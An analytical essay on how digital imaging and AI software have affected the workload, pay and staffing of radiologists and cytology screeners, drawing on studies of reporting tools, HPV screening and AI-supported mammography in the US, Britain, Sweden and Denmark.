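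This suggests that saturation is part of the explanation. By 2005, doctors may have been using the new scanners for most clearly worthwhile purposes, and insurers' rules then discouraged the marginal ones. Bessen's model predicts this pattern for a product whose price keeps falling. The effects of saturation and insurers' pressure are hard to separate, though, because a rule that blocks low-value scans has the most effect when there are many such scans.

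### The job market for radiologists

During the imaging boom, radiologists' median salary rose 57%, from $272,000 in 1998 to $426,000 in 2005 (Yee 2012, *Health Affairs: Imaging growth slowed sharply starting in 2006*). The extra demand raised pay much faster than it raised the number of radiologists, and groups of radiologists could dictate terms to hospitals.

The job market for radiologists had begun to shift toward a surplus before the slowdown was widely known. ACR surveys asked radiologists whether they wanted more or less work if their income changed in proportion, and in 2003 the two answers roughly balanced. *Radiologists want more work, study suggests* (Yee, 2010) reports that by 2007 twice as many wanted more work as wanted less, and that radiologists on average wanted 3.3% more. Jonathan Sunshine, one of the researchers, explained that technologies such as PACS had raised the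 number of procedures a radiologist could do in an hour, and that the workload hadn't grown as fast. The radiologists who wanted more work were already working about 2,100 hours a year, slightly more than those content with their workload, so the 3% surplus did not mean that 3% of radiologists were unemployed.

Hospitals used the surplus to bargain harder with radiologists. Some made their radiologists give up the exclusive right to read scans, so that cardiologists and urologists could read their own. Companies that read scans remotely also competed for hospital contracts, which was much easier now that PACS could send images anywhere.

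New radiologists looking for a first job suffered most. Employers hired 1,069 radiologists in 2013, 30% fewer than the 1,526 forecast, and many trainees took an extra year or two of specialist training while they waited for a job. The financial crisis of 2008 probably made the job shortage worse, because older radiologists whose savings had shrunk put off retiring. Medicare's revaluation of some scan codes also cut what practices earned from each scan. We therefore can't say how many of the missing jobs were due to PACS, but Sunshine's explanation matches the hours formula. Radiologists' hours had held up while imaging grew by double digits, and once growth slowed to 1% to 3% a year, practices could meet the demand with the radiologists they already had.

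## AI in radiology since 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research underlies most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalls in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that Hinton compared radiologists to a coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. In 2025 Hinton said that he had meant only image analysis and that he expected radiologists to work with AI.

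The United States has slightly more radiologists than it did in 2016. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a count by Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale, who found 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The total rose by 12%, and the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology gives a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. On either count the profession grew by about 1% to 2% a year. Residency programmes increased their radiology training places by 33%, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, but training takes five or six years, so many of those recruits have yet to qualify.

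Radiologists' pay has risen much faster than their numbers. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape survey that put average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent* gives $678,000 and dates nearly all the increase to the past four years. Between 2018 and 2022, average pay grew only about 2% a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 radiology vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The total would equal a fifth of the workforce, although employers may advertise the same job more than once.

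Radiologists are also leaving faster. The share who stopped practising each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.0% in 2019 and 2.5% in 2022. Among 38,000 radiologists, the increase since 2014 means about 540 more departures a year, which offsets more than a third of today's training places.

According to Marit Health, the share of American medical students applying to radiology reached a 25-year low of 3.8% in 2015, the year before Hinton spoke. Marit Health blames him for the shortage, arguing that he scared students away, but the poor job market that followed the imaging boom is a likelier reason. Hinton's advice would still have done real damage if hospitals had taken it, because the radiologists who began training in 2016 qualified just as the shortage became acute.

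### Forty-nine scans a day

Radiologists could be in demand because of a Jevons paradox, in which AI made them faster and doctors then ordered even more scans. Another possible explanation is that AI barely changed how fast they work while orders grew for other reasons.

The most useful evidence comes from a December 2025 study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology by Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at Michigan Medicine, and colleagues. They analysed more than 46 million exams read by nearly 1,600 radiologists at about 170 American practice sites. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, volume rose 31% between early 2018 and early 2024, while the average radiologist's daily exams went from 49.1 to 49.4. The practices handled the extra scans mainly by employing 24% more radiologists.

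The published figures are not quite consistent. If 24% more radiologists each worked 5% fewer days and read 0.6% more exams a day, volume would have risen by 18%, less than reported. The daily average probably describes a narrower group, such as radiologists who worked full-time throughout. Dividing the growth in all exams by the growth in all working days gives an increase of about 11% in exams per working day over six years. Even that is under 2% a year, about the pace at which procedures per radiologist were growing in the early 2000s.

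Counting exams also gives an X-ray the same weight as an MRI scan. AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes a study of hospital inpatients in which CT and MRI exams per admission, adjusted for how ill patients were, rose by about a fifth between 2012 and 2023. Doctors' relative value units (RVUs), a measure of their work, rose 81% for CT and 91% for MRI. Radiologists who still read 49 exams a day may therefore be doing more work than in 2018. That would be a gain in productivity, but these figures don't link it to AI.

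Individual radiologists varied widely around the average. In Davenport's study, the top 25% went from 56.6 exams a day to 73.9 and worked 20% more days, while the bottom 25% fell from nearly 79 a day to 54. Since the bottom group started out faster, the researchers seem to have ranked people by how much their volume changed. If so, some of the gap is chance, because radiologists who had an unusually busy quarter in 2018 were likely to have a quieter one later.

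The evidence up to early 2024 shows little productivity gain from AI. The radiologist Ben White, whom Marit Health cites, reaches the same conclusion in discussing the Jevons paradox. Mousa is right that radiologists have become busier, but better machines had not made them much faster, so we can't infer from those years how doctors will respond if reading does speed up. The data also end before most hospitals could buy software that drafts whole reports.

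Patients have begun to wait longer for results. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the ACR's research institute, used Medicare claims to measure the time between an outpatient scan and its interpretation. Iversen (2026), in *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than doubled over past decade*, reports that the average barely changed between 2014 and 2021, then rose sharply, and by 2023 was 113% higher than in 2014. Patients in low-income areas saw the largest increase. The wait grew another 27% in 2024, bringing the ten-year rise to 177%, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

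These are large percentages of a small number. HealthDay's *2014 to 2023 saw increase in imaging turnaround time* (2026) reports that average turnaround time rose from 0.091 days (about 2.2 hours) in 2014 to 0.193 days (about 4.6 hours) in 2023. Radiologists still interpreted most scans on the day of the exam, but the share they read a day or more later rose 2.5-fold (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

The Neiman researchers think radiologists may be at or near full capacity. AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024* reports that waits grew 49% for ultrasound and 35% for X-rays in 2024, but only 12% for CT and 5% for MRI. The researchers point out that CT and MRI earn more RVUs, so a practice with too few radiologists has a reason to read them first.

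Mousa's account of the PACS years depends on doctors ordering more scans when results arrive sooner. Since 2021 results have taken longer, but doctors have not obviously ordered fewer scans. This is only weak evidence against the account, since most doctors still get their report the same day and may not have noticed the delay. This pattern suggests that the specialty now has a backlog.

### Where the extra scans came from

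Aging and population growth together account for perhaps a fifth of the 31% increase in scans that Davenport measured. Aging is the most common explanation for the increase. Issue Number One, published by the City University of New York's journalism school, cites a National Institutes of Health estimate that older people have scans at least twice as often as everyone else. People over 65 rose from about 16% of the population to 18% between 2018 and 2024. If they have twice as many scans, that change raises scans per person by about 2%, and population growth adds another 4% to the total.

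His practices may have taken over some of the rest from others, since they added radiologists faster than the country as a whole. But doctors have also changed their habits. Over about a decade, emergency departments increased CT scans per 1,000 visits by 33% for the head, 53% for the spine, and 77% for the head and neck, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Eric Christensen, who directs research at the Neiman Institute, calls imaging "a diagnostic shortcut" for emergency doctors who have no time for a full examination.

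Demand for imaging is also outgrowing the number of radiologists in Britain, which pays for care very differently. The software company Harrison.ai, in its *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), cites the Royal College of Radiologists' finding that imaging demand grew 8% in 2024 while the number of radiologists grew 4.7%. Fees for each scan therefore can't be the whole reason for the gap.

AI may have added to radiologists' workload by speeding up scanning. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that approved AI tools have made images cheaper and faster to produce, and that this is part of the reason radiologists are busy. This is plausible, and would be a case of technology creating work for one group by making another more productive, but Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't estimate the size of the effect. AI that helps read images can't have had much effect yet. About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely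 in 2025. If each had saved 15% of their reading time, and reading took 36% of their day, as in the hospitals Mousa cites, the profession would have saved under 2% of its hours.

The supply of radiologists could not adjust quickly. In 1997 Congress froze the number of residency places that Medicare funds, and it didn't meaningfully raise the limit until 2021. Marit Health notes that only six of the first 200 new places went to diagnostic radiology, and that residency places in all specialties grew 69% between 2010 and 2025, about twice as fast as in radiology. Because imaging orders were growing over 4% a year and the number of radiologists 1% to 2%, pay and waiting times would have risen even without AI.

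### Tools that find and tools that write

Most radiology AI is either detection software, which marks suspected nodules or fractures on the image, or triage software, which moves urgent cases to the top of the list. Neither does much of the radiologist's work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that such tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to check which marks are real. Andrew Moriarity, president of a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that AI "adds complexity, it adds work". The founder of Qure.ai, which sells detection software to more than 2,100 American hospitals, says the software is meant more for earlier diagnosis than for reducing workload.

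*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, includes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 seconds to 13.3. Reading time fell for X-rays on which the software found nothing and did not change for the rest. A tool that finds more disease also leads to more follow-up scans and appointments, so it is more likely to add to the total work than to reduce it.

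Reporting software writes a draft that the radiologist corrects and signs, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied it in ordinary use at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals around Chicago. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with AI drafts against the same number that those radiologists had reported just before they began using it. Three later studies used other designs:

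- Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, randomly assigned junior radiologists at three Chinese hospitals to work with or without drafts. One from each group reported every patient's X-ray.
- Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore report a set of chest X-rays unaided and then, after a four-week gap, report the same ones with AI.
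- *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a small test in which readers gave the time they had spent on CT scans, with and without drafts.

| Study | Images | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 23,960 X-rays | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 15.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Chest X-rays of 296 patients | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 18.3% |
| Sridharan and colleagues | 1,054 chest X-rays | 2 minutes (median) | 32 seconds (median) | 73% |
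| *NV-Reason-CT* | A small set of CT scans | 26.25 minutes | 13.13 minutes | 50% |

The Northwestern result is the best guide to everyday practice, even though the radiologists weren't randomised. Colleagues without the software got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. Quality also held steady, as radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, and reviewers who didn't know which reports had used AI rated them about equally. The size of the saving is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 8 to 51 seconds, and the estimate comes from fewer than 30 radiologists. The software was an early version from the winter of 2023–24, and its drafts needed heavy editing, especially for non-chest X-rays. Newer software may well save more.

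Bai and colleagues found a similar result with a stronger design. Junior radiologists wrote reports faster with AI, and the reports were better. But a senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised every report, and the researchers did not include that time. A hospital estimating how many radiologists it needs would have to count both the junior and senior radiologists' time.

The Singapore figure is probably close to an upper limit. The radiologists always did the AI session second, on X-rays they had already reported once, and different software timed each session. They took a median of 12 seconds on X-rays that the AI had classed as normal. That may be enough for a clear chest X-ray, or some radiologists may have approved the AI's draft without looking carefully. The researchers did not test accuracy, so we can't tell which.

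None of these studies followed radiologists for long enough to see what they did with the time they saved. Huang and colleagues calculate that the drafts would cut the radiologist shifts needed for their X-rays from 79 to 67, but they did not report that the hospitals scheduled fewer shifts or that anyone read more X-rays in a day. Outside trials, claims of time savings come mostly from vendors. Rad AI says its software, which writes the concluding section of a report, saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift.

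How a 15.5% saving in reporting time affects staffing depends on how much of the day radiologists spend reporting. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, estimates 75% to 80%. The 36% that Mousa cites comes from hospitals where radiologists also teach and do procedures, so private practices that mainly read scans are probably closer to Chang's estimate. At 36%, the software frees under 6% of a radiologist's hours, and volume growing at 4.6% a year would fill that time in about 15 months. At Chang's estimate, it frees 12%, which would take nearly three years to fill.

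### The argument for replacing radiologists

Medicare rarely pays extra for imaging AI, so a hospital that already keeps up with its orders or works to a fixed budget will find the software worth buying only if it replaces radiologists. Some people make this argument about imaging AI in general, but it is too strong for American radiology as a whole while there is a backlog.

The other New York hospital executives on the March 2026 panel largely agreed with Katz. Sandra Scott, who runs the small One Brooklyn Health, said that replacing radiologists with AI would be "a game-changer" for a hospital with thin margins, Radiology Business reports. David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center network, said his network's AI was better than human readers. For women at low risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about three times in 10,000.

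That number is less impressive than it sounds. Only about one in 200 women who attend screening has breast cancer, so a machine that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time. His figure does not show what share of cancers the software misses compared with a radiologist, which would be the useful measure.

In April, Lubarsky said that headlines grouping him with Katz had misrepresented his views. In distilINFO's *AI Will Not Replace Radiologists, CEO Says*, he explains that he wants AI to handle negative scans of low-risk patients so that radiologists can spend their time on difficult ones. "We are not getting rid of a single radiologist," he said, adding that his hospitals send patients to competitors because they don't have enough people to read the scans. Both executives would use the same software in much the same way, but Lubarsky's hospitals would do more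 scans with it because they have a queue. He also complained about paying a radiologist a lot of money to read something a computer can read just as well, which would be a reason to employ fewer radiologists if the queue cleared.

Radiologists responded angrily. The Doctors Council, a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, called on his organisation to "value healers over algorithms". Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, objected on financial grounds. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, he told the American Roentgen Ray Society's April meeting that his system's revenue is largely fixed and that radiologists cost less than 1% of its $9.2 billion budget. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, against a deficit that he expects to reach $1.2 billion within four years. He is right that this would not rescue the system's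 finances, but Katz had promised major savings, not a rescue, and few hospital managers would turn down tens of millions of dollars.

*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) presents three deliberately conflicting job descriptions for a radiologist in 2035, one by each author. Amine Korchi, a radiologist, expects the profession to grow because AI will raise demand for imaging by more than it raises each radiologist's output. Jan Beger, who promotes AI at the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists with harder and better jobs, since he sees no reason for automation to affect radiology differently from other fields. Christoph Agten, also a radiologist, expects a split into well-paid specialists, doctors who do hands-on procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI reports for little more than a trainee's pay.

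All three expect AI to handle most routine reading and a doctor to remain accountable for it. Korchi's claim is equivalent to the hours condition, but the paper does not estimate how strongly demand would respond. Beger and colleagues say the evidence from screening trials does not settle the question, because hospitals could use the time saved either to reduce workloads or to serve more patients.

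I think Beger's version becomes the most likely once the backlog is gone, although this depends on how fast imaging grows without AI. The Neiman Institute projects that, if radiologists keep leaving at the current rate, the country will have 20.9% more of them by 2055, while imaging will grow by between 17% for MRI and 25% for CT, which is under 1% a year and far below recent growth. If the Northwestern saving applied to a radiologist's whole day, each could handle 18% more scans, and the 2055 workforce could handle 43% more than today's. Even after subtracting a current shortage of about 10%, this is slightly more than the projected demand, and better software would widen the surplus. If the gain applied to only a third of the day, it would not quite close the existing shortage. If scans kept growing at 4.6% a year, there would never be a surplus.

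### Reading without a radiologist

In 2025 Mousa listed legal, insurance and technical barriers to software that reads scans alone, and the legal barriers were still mostly in place in late 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, including proof that it will reject images it can't handle. In April 2026 the FDA rejected a company's request to exempt some AI software from its usual clearance process, according to AuntMinnie's *Week in Review* (2026). Even some software that only drafts reports was still awaiting approval. On 30 November 2026 Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) described Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays, as investigational. State rules also matter, and Katz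 was asking fellow executives to help change New York's.

Insuring AI readings has not obviously become easier. Mousa quotes malpractice policies that cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician", and one insurer sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". In 2026 Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* still described vendors as disclaiming responsibility for diagnoses, which would leave hospitals to pay for AI mistakes. Rad AI sells software to radiologists and benefits if they keep their jobs, but Quiroz-Gutierrez, who has no such interest, also found it unclear who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis.

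The technical barriers have weakened the most. Mousa wrote that most tools answered one question about one kind of image, and that their accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a new hospital. Software like Northwestern's now drafts a full report for any plain X-ray. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of the reports that AI wrote on its own and 73.3% of those that radiologists wrote. The AI missed findings in 18.5% of cases and the radiologists in 17.8%. Software that performs this close to radiologists on the most common scan could plausibly read some of those scans alone. There is much less evidence for CT and MRI, and Bai and colleagues found that their software still struggled with fractures.

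A few products already work without a doctor, but their approvals are narrow. One is the diabetic eye test that Medicare pays for. Mousa explains that the clinic may use it only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, that it needs two sharp photographs of each retina, and that the software must stop and refer the patient if the images are poor. The test's maker agrees to cover damages if the clinic follows those rules. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for software that independently reports chest X-rays with no abnormalities. Beger and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet deployed autonomous reporting on the scale that Agten describes.

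Radiologists have meanwhile lost some scan reading to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less training than doctors. These practitioners interpreted 2.52% of Medicare scans in doctors' offices in 2013 and 5.47% in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Share of nonphysician practitioners' imaging interpretation doubles*. Christensen's team attributes the growth largely to a 141% rise in the number of these practitioners who treat Medicare patients.

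## Cervical and breast cancer screening

In organised screening no doctor has to order the test. A health authority invites everyone in a certain age group at fixed intervals, usually free of charge, and the number of tests follows almost mechanically:

tests a year = people eligible × share who attend ÷ years between invitations

This equation does not include how fast staff read the results. The breast screening programme around Copenhagen has little room to grow. Its head, Vejborg (2026), reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69 are eligible, and the programme invites them every two years. At Denmark's attendance rate of about 83%, that would mean some 91,000 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year. If every woman came, there would be 110,000, or 20% more. By the hours formula, radiologists who read 50%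 faster would still spend 20% fewer hours on those 110,000 than they do on mammograms now.

Authorities can also widen the age range or invite people more often. Lower costs make this easier to afford, but screening healthy people does harm as well as good, through false alarms and treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. A health authority may therefore refuse to offer more tests even if they cost nothing. This makes screening the hardest case for the claim that faster work leads to more care.

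### From smears to a virus test

Cervical screening looks for cell changes that can turn into cancer years later. For decades, a nurse or doctor took a sample of cells, and a trained reader called a cytology screener examined every sample under a microscope for abnormal cells. Senior colleagues checked the suspicious slides.

About 99.7% of cervical cancers result from lasting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), writes Saeed-Chesterman (2025) for Britain's Royal College of Pathologists. England, Australia and many other countries now test for the virus before anyone looks at the cells:

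1. A machine tests the sample for high-risk types of HPV.
2. If it finds none, the woman gets a normal result, and nobody reads a slide.
3. If it finds the virus, a screener reads a slide made from the same sample.
4. If the cells look abnormal, a specialist examines the cervix. If they look normal, the programme tests the woman again sooner than usual.

Health services made this change mainly because the virus test misses fewer women at risk, and saved labour as a by-product. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (2024) covers all 11 screening laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales. They received 3.84 million samples and read 548,224 slides, about one for every seven samples. Saeed-Chesterman cites a Public Health England estimate that reading work has fallen by about 70%, which is less than that ratio implies. This is probably because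 the remaining slides are the most likely to contain abnormal cells, which take longer to judge and need more checking.

England reorganised its laboratories at the same time. According to NHS Digital's *Cervical Screening Programme, England*, 48 laboratories originally did this work and three closed before April 2019. The health service moved the work of the other 45 to eight sites over the following year.

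Once it was clear that HPV testing would eliminate most of the screeners' work, laboratories struggled to keep or recruit them. This created a shortage before the new test was in general use, and from 2016–17 women waited longer for their results. To clear the backlog, officials had pilot sites switch more samples to HPV testing early, which freed screeners to help other laboratories.

In *Change for Cytology*, an editorial in The Biomedical Scientist, Sarah May of the Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), the professional body for laboratory staff, expected about 80% fewer laboratories and a corresponding fall in staff numbers. She feared that good staff would leave the health service. Managers tried to keep some of them. In the British Association for Cytopathology's *Calling all cytology screeners*, the breast screening programme invited cytology screeners to retrain as mammographers,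 who take breast X-rays, because many mammographers were retiring. It is unclear how many accepted.

Australia switched to primary HPV screening in December 2017. Bavor, Brotherton and colleagues (2023), in *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia*, interviewed 24 people about the effect on laboratories, and many said laboratories had to make most of their cytologists redundant. The government had planned to start in May but postponed the switch by seven months because a new national register was not ready. Laboratories had already cut staff by then, and some had to hire and train less experienced screeners to read smears for the rest of the year. One interviewee described a lot of absence among staff who had "switched off", and a few screeners failed quality checks, so colleagues had to review a year of their work. The interviews don't measure how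 many people lost their jobs, but they are much more direct evidence of dismissals than anything from radiology's move to digital images.

### Fewer tests as well as fewer readers

A woman without HPV is very unlikely to develop cervical cancer within a few years, so programmes that switched to HPV testing could wait longer between tests. Australia went from two years to five. In 2025, England moved women aged 25 to 49 from three years to five, the interval already used for older women.

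For a woman who always attends and always tests negative, the English change cuts routine tests between the ages of 25 and 64 from about 11 to eight, a fall of 29%. A laboratory that once read 1,000 slides will eventually receive about 710 samples and, if one in seven still needs reading, read about 100 slides. Here a better technology reduced the volume of care, because women want to know that they are not at risk and need fewer tests when each negative result holds for longer.

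Lengthening the interval also makes the work arrive in waves. Suppose a laboratory tests 2,000 women every two years, half of them each year. After a switch to five years, it still does 1,000 tests in each of the first two years, almost none in the next three, and 1,000 again in the sixth. Real waves are flatter because new women join and others come late. But Bavor and colleagues' interviewees expected much lower volumes from 2020, followed by a smaller second peak, and worried they would have to cut staff again shortly before they needed them.

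Self-sampling will add tests. England planned to start offering kits in 2026 to women who had not attended within six months of their invitation. Laboratories can't read cells from the kits, so a woman whose kit shows HPV needs a further sample, which will create work for clinics as well as screeners. HPV vaccination reduces the number of slides to read by preventing infections. Among women offered the vaccine at 12 or 13, cervical cancer rates in their twenties fell by almost 90%.

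### Fewer jobs and a shortage

Britain cut cytology jobs and now has too few cytology staff. In the 2024 survey, every laboratory with vacancies reported difficulty recruiting, and at least 20 of about 76 cytology screeners were due to retire within five years. IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026) gives the survey's total as 60 vacancies in 426 posts, or 14%, although the survey's own summary by grade adds up to 43 vacancies. In the year to March 2024, 89% of women in England got their result within 14 days, against a target of 98%, and slide reading was an important constraint.

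A vacancy rate measures unfilled posts, so it can be high even in an occupation that has lost most of its work. Few people train for a shrinking profession, experienced staff retire, and with only a handful of laboratories left, a screener may have to move to another city to find a post. Laboratories reported in the survey that people were not relocating. Radiologists are scarce while imaging is growing, but cytology staff are scarce even though their work has shrunk, so a shortage alone is poor evidence that technology has expanded an occupation.

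Laboratories may soon need fewer staff hours again. A scanner can photograph the whole slide, and AI then picks out the cells most likely to be abnormal, so the screener judges those instead of searching the slide. IBMS describes a model in which one such system, made by the American company Hologic, cuts the time to review and report a slide from 12.9 minutes to 4.0. Over England's 479,125 slides a year, that would save 71,309 hours, or 69%.

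At 1,600 working hours a year, the saving equals about 45 full-time posts, fewer than the 60 vacancies in Britain. If the model is right, laboratories could adopt the software without dismissing anyone. The saving would be smaller in practice, because the model leaves out most of the scanning work and assumes that the software is as accurate as a microscope. IBMS wants laboratories to use the hours saved for training, backlogs and difficult cases, and argues that they should not automatically cut posts. It represents the staff concerned, so this is its preference rather than a forecast. Britain's screening advisers had not recommended the software for routine use by July 2026, though Scotland had approved it in principle.

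American laboratories can already use it, and they still read many more slides per woman because American doctors often order a smear together with the HPV test. In *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied ProPath, a large Dallas laboratory that adopted Hologic's system in August 2024. They compared the 18 months to June 2024 with the eight months from August.

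| Average per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed by cytologists | 747.8 | 758.4 |
| Cytologists reviewing | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Cases per cytologist | 74.5 | 94.7 |
| Cases reviewed by pathologists | 106.0 | 145.3 |
| Pathologists reviewing | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Each cytologist reviewed 27% more cases, and the laboratory needed 22% fewer cytologists on an average day. It also signed off normal results about 14 hours sooner, yet the number of cases hardly changed. Pathologists, who are doctors, received 37% more cases, partly because the laboratory classed more smears as abnormal, but fewer pathologists worked on smears each day.

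The software probably explains only part of the gain. The researchers tracked eight cytologists individually. The four newer ones went from about 56 cases a day to 109, but they would have become faster with practice anyway. The four experienced ones went from about 100 to 111. They also did quality checks by microscope, which the software does not speed up, so their 11% gain probably understates what it can do. The figures count the people who reviewed smears each day, so they do not show whether ProPath cut jobs or gave its staff other work. One of the researchers works for Hologic.

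### One reader or two

European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, because each misses some cancers. Software can therefore replace one of the readings while a radiologist still reads every mammogram. The largest completed randomised test is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

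In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on the marks after making their own assessment. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

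| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more breast cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They still often had to overrule the software. The researchers told them to recall women with scores in about the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women.

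Finding more cancers is good only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The usual check is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 without it (93 cases). This difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with a rate from 35% lower to 18% higher.

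The AI group had 420 cancers and the other group had 355, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening. Some of the extra 65 would probably have been found at the next screening round, and others might never have caused symptoms. In either case, they give surgeons and pathologists more work, at least in the short run. Hernstrom and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring, but the AI group had 100 low-grade invasive cancers, compared with 67 in the other group.

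Sweden would have to screen 79% more women for radiologists to spend as many hours reading mammograms as before. It invites women about every two years and would have to invite them roughly every 13 months instead, which nobody has proposed. Better attendance would not be enough either, because at a Stockholm hospital where 75% to 80% of invited women attend, full attendance would increase the number screened by at most a third.

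### Where the hours went

That hospital, Capio Sankt Göran, has replaced one of its two readers with AI. In a trial there of 55,581 women, two radiologists found 250 cancers, and one radiologist with AI found 261. The hospital made the change permanent in June 2023. In *One AI, one radiologist*, Nicholls reports that, according to department head Karin Dembrower, radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a queue. She said the queue and the overtime disappeared after the change, and radiologists could concentrate more on women with a diagnosis.

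The hospital did not have to cut posts because AI saves its radiologists too little time to require it. The hospital invites 80,000 women a year, so AI saves it 60,000 to 64,000 readings. Vejborg says a reading takes up to three minutes, and often about one. AI therefore saves roughly 1,000 to 3,200 hours a year, or the work of at most two full-time radiologists. Less overtime alone could account for this.

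Vejborg's programme in the Capital Region of Denmark has used AI since November 2021, mainly to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. One radiologist reads the low-risk mammograms, about two-thirds of the total, and two read the rest, which cut readings by a third. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* reports that the programme found 82 cancers per 10,000 screenings with AI, up from 70, and recalled 20.5% fewer women.

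This comparison is weaker than MASAI's because it is between one year and the next, and many women in the second year had gone longer since their last mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow. The fall in recalls may also be smaller than it looks, because the rate dropped from 3.1% to 2.5% but had already been 2.5% in the previous screening round.

The region began using AI during a staffing crisis. Region Hovedstaden's *Redegørelse om kapacitetsmæssige udfordringer på brystkræftområdet til Task Force for Patientforløb* (2023) reports that in July 2021 the region decided to cut back screening for three months so that staff could examine women with a suspected cancer first. A continuing shortage of breast radiologists then made the delay worse. The interval between screenings, which should be no more than two years and three months, had reached two years and eight months by October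 2022, almost a year after the region began using AI. CPH Post's *Immense numbers of cancer scans in Denmark delayed* reports that the region invited about 70,000 women to screening too late.

AI could not clear this queue because reading mammograms was only part of the work. Vejborg estimates that taking a mammogram takes staff six to ten minutes, while each reading takes one to three. The recovery plan in Herlev og Gentofte Hospital's *Handleplan og scenarier for brystkræftscreening i Region Hovedstaden* (2023) therefore relied on training care assistants to help with screening, buying another X-ray machine, opening at weekends, paying for extra shifts and hiring a private company. As of September 2023, the region expected to meet its guidelines again by the end of the year, according to Region Hovedstaden's *Mammografiscreening og udredning* (2023). The Netherlands had a similar bottleneck,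 a shortage of the radiographers who take the images, and temporarily lengthened its screening interval from two years to three, according to Public Health Rotterdam's *National screening for breast cancer now every three years rather than two*.

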